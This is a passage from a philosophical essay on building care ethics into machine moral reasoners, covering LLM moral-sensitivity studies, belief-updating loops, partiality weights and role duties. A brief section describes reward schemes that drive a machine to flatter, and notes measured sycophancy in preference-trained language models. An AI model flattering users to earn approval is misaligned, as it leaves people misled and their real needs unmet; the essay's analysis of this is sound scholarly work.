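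Nobody can list all the facts of a case, so a defender of the reasoner cannot fix an incomplete first description by saying that the module should get all of them. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, point out that any real scene can be described in infinitely many ways, and that people who write test cases edit them to make them manageable. They keep the details whose moral importance is obvious, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie", leave out the weather and the furniture, and finish with a forced choice. Readers then assume that whatever remains must matter. The survey question about pill sorting is typical of such editing.

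### Whether a machine can learn to notice

People are not born attentive either, and perhaps a machine could learn attentiveness the same way they do. Berberich and Diepold (2018) proposed something similar in *The Virtuous Machine*, starting from Aristotle's remark that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people learn through experience. They suggested three sources of feedback for a learning machine: other people's reactions when it behaves badly, its own review of past actions, and the example of people who behave well. Their proposal was based on virtue ethics, but a care ethicist could accept most of it.

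Language models make it possible to test part of the idea by giving them an open description and asking what matters in it. Kilov and colleagues ran two such experiments. In the first, six language models and a group of lay people responded to 12 vignettes from published datasets. Both groups listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs without being told which were human. These raters preferred four of the models to the lay people at identifying the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any measure.

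For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new vignettes without morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the lay people at picking out what mattered. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a score that corresponds to winning about 41% of its comparisons with them. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people. The comparison favored the humans somewhat, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each vignette but used each model's first answer. However, they treated the models the same way in both experiments, and the models' advantage disappeared when the vignettes no longer highlighted the important facts.

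Those six models are now well out of date. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 vignettes. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a vignette, first without added noise and then with it. The noise was irrelevant detail, an unrelated chat history, or one of 30 short emotional stories from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which had reached a more pessimistic result. The researchers converted the lists into vectors and scored how similar they were in meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

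The average similarity between the clean and noisy lists was 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for two unrelated vignettes scored 0.57 to 0.69, so the noise changed the content fairly little, although it often changed how many features a model listed. A much smaller and older model scored close to the level for unrelated vignettes in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

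This is good evidence that current models can still identify an obvious moral feature when it is surrounded by irrelevant detail, but weaker evidence that they would notice a subtle one. To get clear examples, the researchers kept only vignettes with a high proportion of moral vocabulary, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2025 experiment did. They also acknowledge that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time, and that reasoning about a text is not the same as competence in practice.

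A care ethicist would also doubt the method because it depends on separating relevant from irrelevant details in advance. Two experts agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. But in the pill box case, a remark about the poor light over the kitchen table seems irrelevant and may still explain the mistake.

Looking inside the models has not settled what they respond to. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in 14 models. Heads selected for their response to moral sentences responded about as strongly to sentences about other norms, with a ratio of 1.04 for sentences with cue words and 0.99 for those without. An engineer therefore can't identify these heads as the place where a model perceives moral features.

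The reply that perception can be learned seems right for written descriptions, where newer results are encouraging. But it is still mostly untested for a helper who has to watch a woman's hands and face and decide what is worth describing.

### What the cared-for contributes

The second half of the moral work begins after the helper has acted. Noddings's later paper sets out three conditions for a caring relation between a carer (A) and a cared-for (B).

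First, A gives B open attention, putting her own projects aside as far as possible until she has heard what B is going through. Second, A undergoes motivational displacement, in which her energy shifts towards B's need, and she responds to it. She need not grant what B wants, since she may disapprove of it or lack the means, but she tries to answer in a way that preserves the relation. Third, B acknowledges the care.

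Noddings requires little acknowledgement from the person cared for, who need not be grateful or even address the carer. A student may happily carry on with work the teacher encouraged, a baby may wriggle and smile, and a patient may sigh with relief. Without any acknowledgement, there is no caring relation, although the carer still deserves credit for trying.

A does not control whether the third condition is met, which makes the condition awkward for a system that ends with a verdict. A helper can choose the best available action given everything she knows and still not have cared for the woman, in Noddings's sense, if the woman does not receive it as care. Outcomes matter to utilitarians too, but they count the woman's reaction as one effect on her welfare among others, and an action she never noticed could still be the best one.

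Tronto instead treats the response, in her phase of care-receiving, as evidence of whether the care met the need. Pirni and colleagues quote her warning that carers who overlook it "lose the ability to assess how adequately care is provided". The two accounts differ over a patient in a deep coma. Taken strictly, Noddings's conditions rule out a caring relation with someone who can't acknowledge anything, whereas Tronto can say that nurses care for the patient but find it harder to check how well. Tronto's version is also easier to implement in a machine, which can use a response as information even if nobody has settled whether a machine can be part of a caring relation.

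### A loop that revises its estimate

The nearest formal counterpart comes from research on how machines can learn what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns points to outcomes, and the machine learns to collect as many points as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person, infers which reward function would explain the person's behaviour, and then pursues that reward itself. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, sees something of a caregiving relationship here, because the more capable party takes on the goals of the less capable one. He compares the technique to the behaviour of eighteen-month-old children, who will open a door for an adult whose hands are full.

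To cover responsiveness as well, the machine has to keep going after it acts. It estimates the need, acts, observes the response, and revises the estimate. If *b*(*n*) is its belief that the person has need *n*, and it sees response *o* after taking action *a*, the new belief is

*b*′(*n*) = *P*(*o* | *n*, *a*) *b*(*n*) / *Σ*ₘ *P*(*o* | *m*, *a*) *b*(*m*),

where *P*(*o* | *n*, *a*) is how likely the response would be if *n* were the real need. The sum in the denominator runs over all the needs on the machine's list and makes the beliefs add up to 1.

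Suppose that the helper believes with probability 0.6 that the woman wants reassurance, and with probability 0.4 that she wants help with the mistake. It tells her that it went well. She says, "Don't humour me." The helper's model gives this reply a probability of 0.1 if she wanted reassurance and 0.7 if she wanted help. The calculation is then:

- reassurance: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and 0.06 / 0.34 ≈ 0.18
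- help: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and 0.28 / 0.34 ≈ 0.82

The helper now shows her which compartment to check, and watches what she does next.

This captures a fair amount of what Tronto describes. The woman's reaction counts as evidence about her need, one sentence from her can overturn the helper's first guess, and the process has no fixed end. It also offers some protection against paternalism, since a paternalistic carer has in effect stopped revising their beliefs about what the other person needs. HERA revised its beliefs by the same rule, but it did not use Mr Smith's reaction to being lied to as evidence.

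Adam Poulsen argues in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that good care depends on decisions made within the relationship as it unfolds, so a care robot should adapt to each person while it is running. He would allow this only within situations that its designers have limited in advance.

The loop can update beliefs only about the needs on its list. Suppose the list also includes a need to be left alone to find the mistake herself, and the starting beliefs are 0.5 for reassurance, 0.3 for help and 0.2 for being left alone. Someone who wants to be left alone is as likely to say "Don't humour me" as someone who wants help, so the probability is 0.7 for both. The updated beliefs are 0.125, 0.525 and 0.35, in the same order. The earlier figure of 0.82 for help was so high partly because the designer had not thought of the third need. A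 language model could suggest further needs as the conversation goes on, which makes an incomplete list less of an obstacle than it was for hand-written systems, though the suggestions are only as good as the model's interpretation of the situation.

A more serious difficulty is that the helper's action affects the response. Most people smile when praised. If the woman would smile at "it went well" with probability 0.9 when she wants reassurance and 0.8 when she wants help, a smile raises the estimated probability that she wants reassurance only from 0.6 to about 0.63, so a well-built loop would learn almost nothing from it. But if the designer rewards the machine for each smile, flattery earns the most points whether she needs reassurance or help, and the pill stays in the wrong compartment.

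In Christian's example of what such rewards can do, the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and soon found her force-feeding him water. Developers take a similar risk when they train a language model on which of two answers people prefer, and researchers have measured the resulting tendency to flatter, known as sycophancy. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), which draws on care ethics to think about emotional support from chatbots, adds that making someone feel better is not a sufficient test. One also has to ask how the support affects her connections with other people and how dependent it makes her.

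Even an honest response can be the wrong one. A machine that adopts a compulsive gambler's apparent goals becomes an enabler, as Christian notes, and parents often have to refuse what a child plainly wants. He considers several grounds for a machine to refuse. It could defer to what the person's future self would thank it for, to the higher of two conflicting goals, or to some objective idea of well-being. It could also have aims of its own that override the person's, like a parent who won't let a child put metal into a socket. He does not choose among these, and each would require the designer to build in something the machine could not learn by watching the person.

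Finally, some people cannot respond, or can respond only faintly. If a patient's behaviour would be the same whatever she needed, every likelihood in the formula is equal and the beliefs stay at 0.6 and 0.4 however often the loop runs. A human carer would look for other evidence, such as the patient's pulse or a daughter's memory of what her mother used to like. A machine could use this evidence too if somebody gave it access. Designers can also create the problem, as Ramanayake and Nallur did by limiting their simulated resident to two replies.

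### Whether a machine can care

Even if someone solved all of this and built a helper that noticed the right things and adjusted well to what it heard, many people would still say that it did not care about the woman. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that caring in close human relationships means being moved by concern for the other person's well-being for its own sake, and that helpful acts are not enough, since people also help each other for pay. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models do not have it.

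The objection applies specifically to Noddings's second condition, motivational displacement. The loop has stand-ins for attention and acknowledgement, but adopting someone's goal as a number to maximise is at best an imitation of motivational displacement. Noddings describes a similar human case, in which a worn-out carer may find that she no longer cares and resolve to do what the other person needs *as though* she did. Noddings calls this very dangerous and says that the carer must then monitor the situation in a way she would not need to if she cared. A tired carer can recover, but a machine that feels nothing would be in this state permanently. However, the loop already does the constant monitoring that Noddings prescribes.

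The missing motive may matter even if the help is good, because it affects what the person can rely on. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that people may infer from a companion's behaviour that it has their best interests at heart and won't betray them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a related worry, which it calls the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. If so, its good behaviour in familiar cases is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. This reason for caution about trusting such systems is empirical, and tests could weaken it. The motive may also matter because being cared about is itself part of what people want from care, and better performance would not address that.

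One reply is that care is a practice and the carer's inner state does not matter. Bubeck comes closest to saying this, since her definition of care treats the attitude of whoever meets the need as irrelevant. Noddings and Held both reject her view. Held thinks care matters partly because it expresses attitudes and relationships, and Noddings points to Nurse Ratched in *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, who does a caregiver's work but does not care. The example is weaker than it looks, because Ratched is also bad at meeting her patients' needs, and Tronto could fault her for that without mentioning her feelings.

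Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, describes care as a set of skills that people can cultivate, and explicitly not as a feeling of affection. One is receptivity, the capacity to be moved by something as important before calculating its usefulness. Another is the nerve to commit to a person or project without guarantees. But these skills presuppose someone to whom things matter, and Rousse quotes Haugeland with approval, so calling care a skill does not by itself strengthen the case for machine care. He thinks that current AI systems cater to people by giving them what they want, and he asks designers to support people's own capacity to care. The reply that care is a practice therefore works for accounts like Bubeck's, and for Tronto's if one reads her phases as tasks, but it does not follow merely from the claim that care is more than a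 feeling.

A second reply is that people and machines provide care together, which does not require claiming that the machine itself cares. *It's still 100% on me* (2026), on AI tools for physicians, uses the term "care ecologies" for the networks of people, objects and environments in which care takes place. Good care is then a joint effort, and patients contribute to it by putting time and energy into following a doctor's directions. Tronto's phases already allow for a division of labour. A robot could notice that the woman has hesitated over the same compartment three times and tell her daughter, who phones her. Because the daughter cares about her mother, nobody has to decide whether the robot does too.

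The second reply seems stronger. It fits the way most care already works, and it suits monitoring and reminders especially well. But it offers less to someone who has only the machine, and it depends on people continuing to do their part. *It's still 100% on me* reports that worries about legal consequences can keep physicians from caring practices when they use AI tools. Christian adds that true care should leave people able to care for one another. In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, quoted in the journalist Nicholas Thompson's newsletter, Pope Leo XIV fears that people who receive imitated care may gradually lose the desire for human connection. Carers could also lose the habit of caring. If a daughter starts to skip her Sunday visits because the robot reports that her mother's pills are in order, her mother may get every dose on time but have nobody left who is moved by how she is.

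## Particular relationships and weights for closeness

A care ethics module has to represent partiality, and the obvious way to do so is to give each person a number for how close they are to whoever is acting.

### A weight for each relationship

The simplest model takes the utilitarian sum of benefits and multiplies each person's benefit by a weight:

*V*(*a*) = *Σ*ⱼ *w*(*r*ᵢⱼ) *u*ⱼ(*a*)

Here *i* is the agent, *r*ᵢⱼ is the relationship between the agent and person *j*, *w* is the weight attached to that relationship, and *u*ⱼ(*a*) is the benefit of action *a* to person *j*. The sum runs over everyone the action affects. If every weight is 1, the result is ordinary utilitarianism.

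Suppose a daughter has a free afternoon and could either visit her mother in a rest home or help a stranger. She gives her mother a weight of 3 and the stranger a weight of 1. A visit would bring her mother a benefit of 2, which counts as 6. The daughter should visit her mother if helping the stranger would bring a benefit of 5, but help the stranger if it would bring a benefit of 7. In this model, closeness matters but can be outweighed, which is roughly what most people believe.

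The weights depend on who is acting. If the stranger has a son who faces the same choice and uses the same weights, the son compares 15 for his own parent with 2 for the daughter's mother. Philosophers call such a theory agent-relative or agent-centred, because it gives different people different aims. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that the contrast between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories is more important than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories. If he is right, a care ethicist could accept adding up weighted values and still disagree with the utilitarian about whether the weights should have the subscript *i*. HERA has no such subscript, so it cannot represent the fact that Mr Smith is somebody's father.

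The model also turns every preference into a requirement. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, distinguishes cases where one may favour a friend from cases where one must. In his example of a permission, which uses nearly the same numbers, one may give a long-term friend two units of happiness rather than give a stranger five. To allow for permissions, a designer can keep two rankings, one weighted for closeness and one unweighted, and forbid an action only if some alternative ranks higher in both.

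| Benefit to the stranger | Without weights (mother, stranger) | With weights (mother, stranger) | What the daughter may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 5 | 6, 5 | either |
| 7 | 2, 7 | 6, 7 | only help the stranger |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a theory with a similar structure, in which one of the two rankings gives the agent's own interests ten times the weight of anyone else's. It concedes that the number ten seems arbitrary. The daughter's weight of 3 seems just as arbitrary. A designer could estimate her weight from people's actual choices, but would then copy whatever favouritism those choices contain.

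Harm is a more serious problem. Suppose the daughter could take a painkiller from another resident, which would give her mother a benefit of 2 and harm the resident by 5. The model gives 6 − 5 = 1, so under the model she should take it. Lange allows that one may sometimes harm somebody to give a sister a badly needed benefit when one could not do so for a stranger. But that only lowers the threshold for causing harm, whereas the formula has no such threshold, because it treats taking something from a person the same as failing to give it. The designer would have to add a separate rule against stealing.

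### Duties that belong to roles

Rules of this sort suggest a different way to write down partiality, as duties that people have because of their roles:

if *R*(*i*, *j*), then *O*(*i* → *j*, *φ*)

If *i* stands in role *R* to *j*, then *i* owes it to *j* to do *φ*. For example, a daughter owes her mother company, and a nurse owes a patient the right dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* defines such obligations as owed to particular people, in contrast to natural duties, which we owe to everyone simply as persons. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, add that these obligations can bind us even when we could do more good by ignoring them, and that we do not acquire all of them voluntarily, since we do not choose our parents.

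The arrow in the formula shows to whom a duty is owed, which a weight cannot do. If the daughter breaks her promise to visit, she wrongs her mother in particular, and she cannot make up for it by giving another resident an even better afternoon. With weights, a large enough benefit to the other resident would outweigh the broken promise.

But the list of duties is not enough when two of them conflict. If the daughter's son has a fever on the same Sunday, she owes her afternoon to both him and her mother, and the designer has to either rank the roles or measure urgency, which reintroduces weights. The duties are also fairly general. A daughter typically owes her mother company, but this mother may want to be left alone today.

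### One thought too many

Both forms face an objection from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man can rescue only one of two people from drowning, and one of them is his wife. Callcut reports that Charles Fried, whom Williams was answering, thought the man could save his wife because, once impartial considerations favoured neither person, it was no more unfair to decide by the accident that he was her husband than by a lottery. Williams replied that this kind of justification "provides the agent with one thought too many". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that the man's wife might hope he was motivated only by the thought that she was his wife, and not also by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations.

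The weighted formula gives the right answer in this case, since 3 times the value of a life is more than the value of one life. Williams objects to the reasoning the man uses to reach that answer.

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) gives two examples that happen to match the two formulas. John is a devoted husband. When a friend praises his devotion, he says that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what his wife Anne needs. Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen says that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that the two had agreed to stick together. John's explanation resembles the weighted sum, and Helen's resembles the list of duties. Neither person is selfish or cold, but Anne might be hurt by John's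 explanation, and Lisa might find Helen's chilling.

This matters for machines too, because people often want to know a helper's reasons. Some designers try to provide them, as Lindner and colleagues did with a robot that explains its verdicts aloud. If a woman asks her companion robot why it stays with her and it truthfully mentions a weight of 3, she may feel much as Anne would, but answering "because it's you" would be a lie.

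### Replacement, history and the relationship itself

The weighted model ranks two people equally if they have the same weight and the same need. If a nurse has two such patients, each visit scores 3 × 2 = 6, and she may as well toss a coin. This is a good result for a nurse, since favoring either patient would be unfair.

Suppose a woman's mother dies and the care home asks her to befriend a new resident, who has the same needs and in time gets the same weight. The total is then the same as before and the model records no loss, which is a bad result for a daughter. This is the replacement problem. In *Improvisational Agency*, Bagley describes the puzzle about love behind it. Love should respond to something special about a person, but it should also appreciate her as a particular individual rather than as one of the people who have those qualities. The formula represents the mother only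 as a member of a class, here everyone with a weight of 3 and a need of 2. A designer could prevent the swap by attaching the weight to the mother's name instead of to the relationship, but the model would then contain no reason for giving her the weight.

Role-indexed duties do a little better, because helping one person does not fulfill a duty to another. Still, these duties are owed to whoever fills the role. When a patient goes home, the nurse has the same duties to the next patient in the bed, but a daughter's duties to a parent do not transfer to someone else in this way.

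Her mother is irreplaceable partly because of their history. Railton points out that a relationship involves shared history and expectations as well as momentary experiences, and that people who were once close can keep a sense of duty after the affection has gone. Lange lists break-ups, divorces and friendships that deteriorate among the topics that philosophers of partiality have only begun to study. A designer could let *w* rise with the years and fall after a betrayal, but history also affects what one should do. After a year of Sundays, the daughter may know that her mother hates praise for small things because her late husband used to praise her as if she were a child. The formula can include this as a lower benefit from praise, but only if someone who knows the history has already worked out what follows from it.

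Finally, the model omits the relationship itself. Suppose a robot can sort the pills as well as the daughter can, so that the mother gains 2 either way, and the daughter loses 1 by making the trip. If the daughter gives her mother and herself a weight of 3 each, visiting scores 6 − 3 = 3 and sending the robot scores 6. The robot scores higher because the model counts only what each person gains or loses. A designer could add a term for what an action does to the relationship. If this term adds 4 for the visit, visiting scores 7 and becomes the better option.

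Railton, himself a consequentialist, thinks that happiness is one of several things valuable in themselves, and that friendship is another. He therefore disagrees with the utilitarian who might call the extra term unnecessary because it only stands for the pleasure the two of them take in the visit. One may still worry that putting a number on a relationship treats it as something to be traded away, since enough good elsewhere will outweigh it. Railton answers that "strength is not the same as structure". A parent can be committed to a spouse and to a child for their own sakes, although at most one of those commitments can take priority when they conflict. This seems right, and it means that the extra term does not demean the relationship, though its size is as arbitrary as the weight was.

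There is also a dispute about whether the relationship is what justifies partiality at all. Lange sets out the main candidates, and each would change the formula in its own way:

- **The agent's projects.** Williams thought that some of our projects give our lives their meaning, so the weights would measure how much a person matters to the agent's life. But someone can give up playing the drums without wronging anybody, and a daughter cannot drop her mother like that.
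- **The relationship.** This view supports the extra term. Its critics say that people who help a friend are thinking about the friend and not about the friendship.
- **The individual.** On this view, the mother herself is the reason, and the relationship only makes her needs into reasons for her daughter. The weight then works like a switch, 1 for people one is close to and 0 for everyone else. Critics complain that strangers end up with no claims on us, and a weight of 0 has exactly that effect.

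### What the replies can meet

Agent-relative consequentialists think they can accommodate most of this. They hold that people should bring about the best outcome, but that the ranking of outcomes can differ from person to person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Dreier's remark that it is "pretty plausible" that I should prefer the safety of my children to the safety of yours, and that you should prefer the reverse. Douglas Portmore builds a theory on this idea, in which whether an act is right depends on the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome to those of the alternatives. An outcome here is everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including who did it and what had happened between the people involved.

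The daughter can therefore rank an afternoon in which she keeps her own mother company above one in which someone equally needy gets equally good company, and she need not derive that ranking from a sum of benefits. This deals with replacement, history and the value of the relationship, at least for verdicts. It does not answer Williams's objection, which was not about the verdict.

Some critics also think it gets the explanation backwards. They would say the daughter should prefer to keep her promise because breaking it is wrong, whereas Portmore says breaking it is wrong because of what she should prefer. For someone building a module, the method matters more than this dispute. The general recipe for turning another theory into a ranking of outcomes is to place the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids. The philosopher Seth Lazar does something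 like this with his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. The recipe can fail if the theory's judgements run in a circle, with *a* better than *b*, *b* better than *c* and *c* better than *a*. Otherwise it ought to work for care ethics too.

But the recipe works only once someone has reached the verdicts. A carer who has spent time with the woman at the table can say what should happen, and a programmer can then write a ranking that matches the carer's judgement. That ranking doesn't help with the next person, so being able to put partiality into a formula helps the designer less than it seems to.

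Railton responds to Williams's objection by distinguishing a criterion of what makes an act right from a decision procedure for choosing what to do. A consequentialist can keep the best outcome as the criterion and still avoid calculating, because people who calculate all the time make worse friends and often produce worse results. Similarly, a tennis player obsessed with winning may win more often once he learns to concentrate on the game for its own sake.

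Railton's example of someone who lives this way is Juan, who says he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. He adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, but only after a friend presses him about needier people. Juan meets what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He does not usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

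Juan and Linda live apart during the week and normally meet every other weekend. One week Linda seems depressed, and Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan does the wrong thing. But Juan may be right to have the character that leads him to make the trip, because a man who could stay home and write the cheque would be less devoted to Linda, and might become cynical and do less good over his life.

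This answers much of Williams's objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the objection applies to versions of utilitarianism that keep the criterion and the decision procedure "in communication with each other", and Juan mostly keeps them apart. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the problem goes beyond a person's motives, because the conditions under which someone would end a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is, and Juan's conditions are still consequentialist. Railton had anticipated part of this reply, holding that "contingency is not expendability" and that moral character often enters into people's commitments anyway. Linda could reasonably want a husband who would leave her if staying did enough harm to others. The disagreement is about how readily Juan would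 leave, and he seems unlikely to do so easily.

Juan's trip comes out as wrong on this account, which gives a care ethicist a different reason to be dissatisfied. Lange says that such accounts debunk permissions to be partial instead of explaining them, since they let us favour our friends only where that happens to be best for everyone. The weight *w* stays at 1, and only Juan's habits are partial.

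*The Alienation Objection* describes a gentler consequentialist answer, which it calls the subsumption strategy. On this view, concern for the general good can consist of direct concern for particular people, so nobody has to care about a total. That would make John sound less distant from Anne, but it would not give her any priority over the others he cares about.

Some philosophers prefer to say that we have duties to particular people. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, defends relationship duties that are neither identical to our impartial obligations nor derived from them. Others try to derive such duties from something more general, such as promises, gratitude or, in Stephanie Collins's case, dependency. Both kinds of duty deal well with promises and shared history, and with half of the replacement problem, since I cannot fulfil my duty to you by helping somebody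 else. The example of Helen shows that they do not answer Williams's objection. However, their defenders can adapt Railton's reply and say that a duty can make it right to sit with a friend without being what the person sitting there has in mind. Railton himself says that someone who believes in duties could adapt several of his arguments.

The two-level move is harder to apply to a multi-theory reasoner. Its modules score actions at the moment of choice, so each module uses its criterion as its decision procedure, as John does. To avoid this, a designer would have to use the criterion beforehand, to choose or train a helper that then attends to the woman without consulting any weights. That is possible, but the reasoner would then have no care ethics module to produce a verdict alongside the others.

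### Whose relationships count

So far the agent *i* has been a person. When a machine acts, somebody has to decide whose relationships go into *r*ᵢⱼ, and the choice can change what the machine does. Suppose it is three in the morning and the mother is anxious. If her robot phoned the daughter, the mother would gain 2 and the daughter, who has work in the morning, would lose 5.

If the robot weights people by its own relationships, the mother gets a weight of 3 because she is its user, and the daughter gets 1 because she is a stranger to it. The call scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot wakes the daughter. If the robot uses the mother's relationships instead, the daughter also gets a weight of 3. The call then scores 6 − 15 = −9, so the robot sits up with the mother itself. Most mothers would probably want a robot that uses their relationships.

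It is unclear whether a machine has the kind of relationships that justify partiality. Lange raises the question for robots and leaves it open. The best argument that it does is that the user comes to depend on it, and making someone vulnerable to our actions is a standard ground for a special duty. But the company that sold her the robot created that dependence, so the duty seems to fall on the company at least as much as on the machine. Special duties based on a role are easier to defend. A nurse owes her patient things that she does not owe others, without claiming to love him, and a designer could give a robot similar duties towards its user.

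The user's relationships with her family and carers have a better claim to count, since they matter to her whatever one thinks about machines. They are also what a machine can most easily damage. In the pills example, with a model that had no term for the relationship, the robot went and the daughter stayed at home. A robot whose model included the term might leave the last row of the box for Sunday, or remind the daughter that her mother likes to do it with her. It would still need some judgement, because the mother may have good reasons for not wanting to see her son, and a relative who visits every week may be stealing from her.

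### Favouritism

This section assumes that some partiality is good, but critics of care ethics suspect that it is just favouritism. Care ethicists have worried about this too. Tronto calls the danger parochialism. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), she warned that people see the caring relationships they are in as the most important ones, so a mother may come to think that her own children's needs matter more than those of all other children. To counter this, she wanted to combine care with a theory of justice and with democratic decisions about who cares for whom.

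Lange describes a version of the charge, known as the distributive objection, that does not depend on anyone's bad motives. In a society of three people, A and B become friends. They have the pleasure of the friendship and special claims on each other, while C has neither. Favours that A might have done for C go to B, and when A can help only one of them, C loses out. If A gives B's needs a weight of 3 and C's a weight of 1, A will help C only when C needs help more than three times as much as B. The people with the fewest relationships, who are often most in need of care, get the lowest weight from everybody.

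The usual answer is that A owes B, a friend, more than before but owes C, a stranger, no less. The weighted formula cannot distinguish giving friends more from giving strangers less, because weights of 3 and 1 rank every pair of options the same way as weights of 1 and ⅓. Role-indexed duties can express the difference, because they add special duties to the general duties A owes everyone. This is an advantage, although A will still choose B over C when only one afternoon is free. A designer who wants to keep the weights could guarantee everyone a minimum and apply the weights only to what is left.

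Held answers by limiting where partiality applies. In *The Ethics of Care*, she gives justice priority in the law and care priority among family and friends, where the basic requirements of justice must still be met. Likewise, we expect a nurse to spend her day off with her own father, but we would be appalled if she moved him up the queue for surgery. In the formula, *w* would have to depend on the setting as well as the relationship, and a hospital ward robot should probably give all patients equal weight. Held also thinks that people who care for someone are mainly trying to preserve the relation between them rather than pursue their own interests, which is a fair reply to the charge of selfishness but doesn't help C.

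Marilyn Friedman, a feminist philosopher, is more willing to grant the critics' point. In *What Are Friends For?* (1993), she argues that partiality is only as good as the relationship it serves, so loyalty within an abusive family may have little value. She also points out that looking after one's own works well only for people whose families and friends have something to give. Where many families are poor, it leaves many people without good care. This objection has some force against care robots that put their owners first. Such robots give more help to people who can afford them, while a rest home resident who has no visitors may not have a robot either.

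## Whether care can be stated as rules or weighted principles

Weights for closeness are one use of the additive model from principle-based encoding, which combines duty levels *d*ₖ(*a*) with fixed weights *w*ₖ:

score(*a*) = *Σ*ₖ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ(*a*).

Many care ethicists doubt that a formula like this could capture care. For the simplest version of the formula, a two-line proof supports them.

### A case that fixed weights get wrong

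A woman takes a tablet every evening at six. At half past six, the tablet is still in its box, and her helper has already reminded her once. If she asked that morning for a second reminder whenever she forgets, the helper should give her one. If she never asked, the helper should leave her alone, because she heard the first reminder and can make up her own mind.

A designer who notices this might add her request to the model as one more consideration, *x*, which is 1 if she asked and 0 if she did not, with a weight *v*. The gap between the two scores is then

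score(remind) − score(wait) = *Σ*ₖ *w*ₖ [*d*ₖ(remind) − *d*ₖ(wait)] + *v*(*x* − *x*).

The last term is always zero, because whether she asked is the same for both options. The gap therefore does not depend on *x*, and the machine gives the same verdict in both cases, whatever weights the designer picks.

Suppose protecting her health has weight 1, leaving her in peace has weight 2, and her request has weight 4. Reminding her fully meets the duty to protect her health (+1) and fully violates the duty to leave her in peace (−1), while waiting scores 0 on both.

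| | She did not ask | She asked |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her again | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Waiting wins by one point each time, and weighting her request more heavily would raise both numbers in the last column equally. The same happens with any other circumstance the options share, such as whether she has guests or lost her husband in the spring. Most of what a carer knows about someone is facts like these, and if the designer enters them this way, they can't change what the machine does.

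### Interaction terms

The designer can fix the model by replacing the term for her request with 4*xr*, where *r* is 1 for reminding and 0 for waiting. If she asked, reminding now scores −1 + 4 = 3 and waiting still scores 0. If she did not ask, reminding still scores −1, so the machine waits. Statisticians call 4*xr* an interaction term because the effect of her request depends on the option.

Some designers already multiply where adding would give silly results. *Moral Coppélia*, by Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, describes a moral reasoner for medical dilemmas that mostly follows the additive model. It scores an action by multiplying how far it serves each of four moral goals by that goal's importance, then adding the results. But it calculates a patient's capacity to make a deliberate decision as information × cognitive functioning × reflection, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient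 who has all the facts and full cognitive functioning but has not thought about the decision gets 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. An average would give her two thirds, as if being well informed could make up for not having thought about the decision.

One interaction term may not be enough, though. The woman's request might have no weight while she has guests and a reminder would embarrass her, unless she cannot safely miss the tablet. To allow for every such combination, the designer needs a separate number for each subset of the features. A set of *n* yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for three features and 1,048,576 for twenty.

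That is the worst case. If features interact only in pairs, twenty of them need 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 numbers, which a team could estimate from data. Neural networks also find interactions without anyone listing them. But nobody knows in advance which combinations will matter when caring for a particular person, and one that occurs once in ten years may matter a great deal.

### Setting the duty levels case by case

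The other repair keeps the formula but changes its inputs. Suppose one of the duties is to respect the woman's wishes. Reminding her meets this duty (+1) if she asked for it and violates it (−1) if she did not. Her request no longer cancels out, because it now determines how a second reminder is scored.

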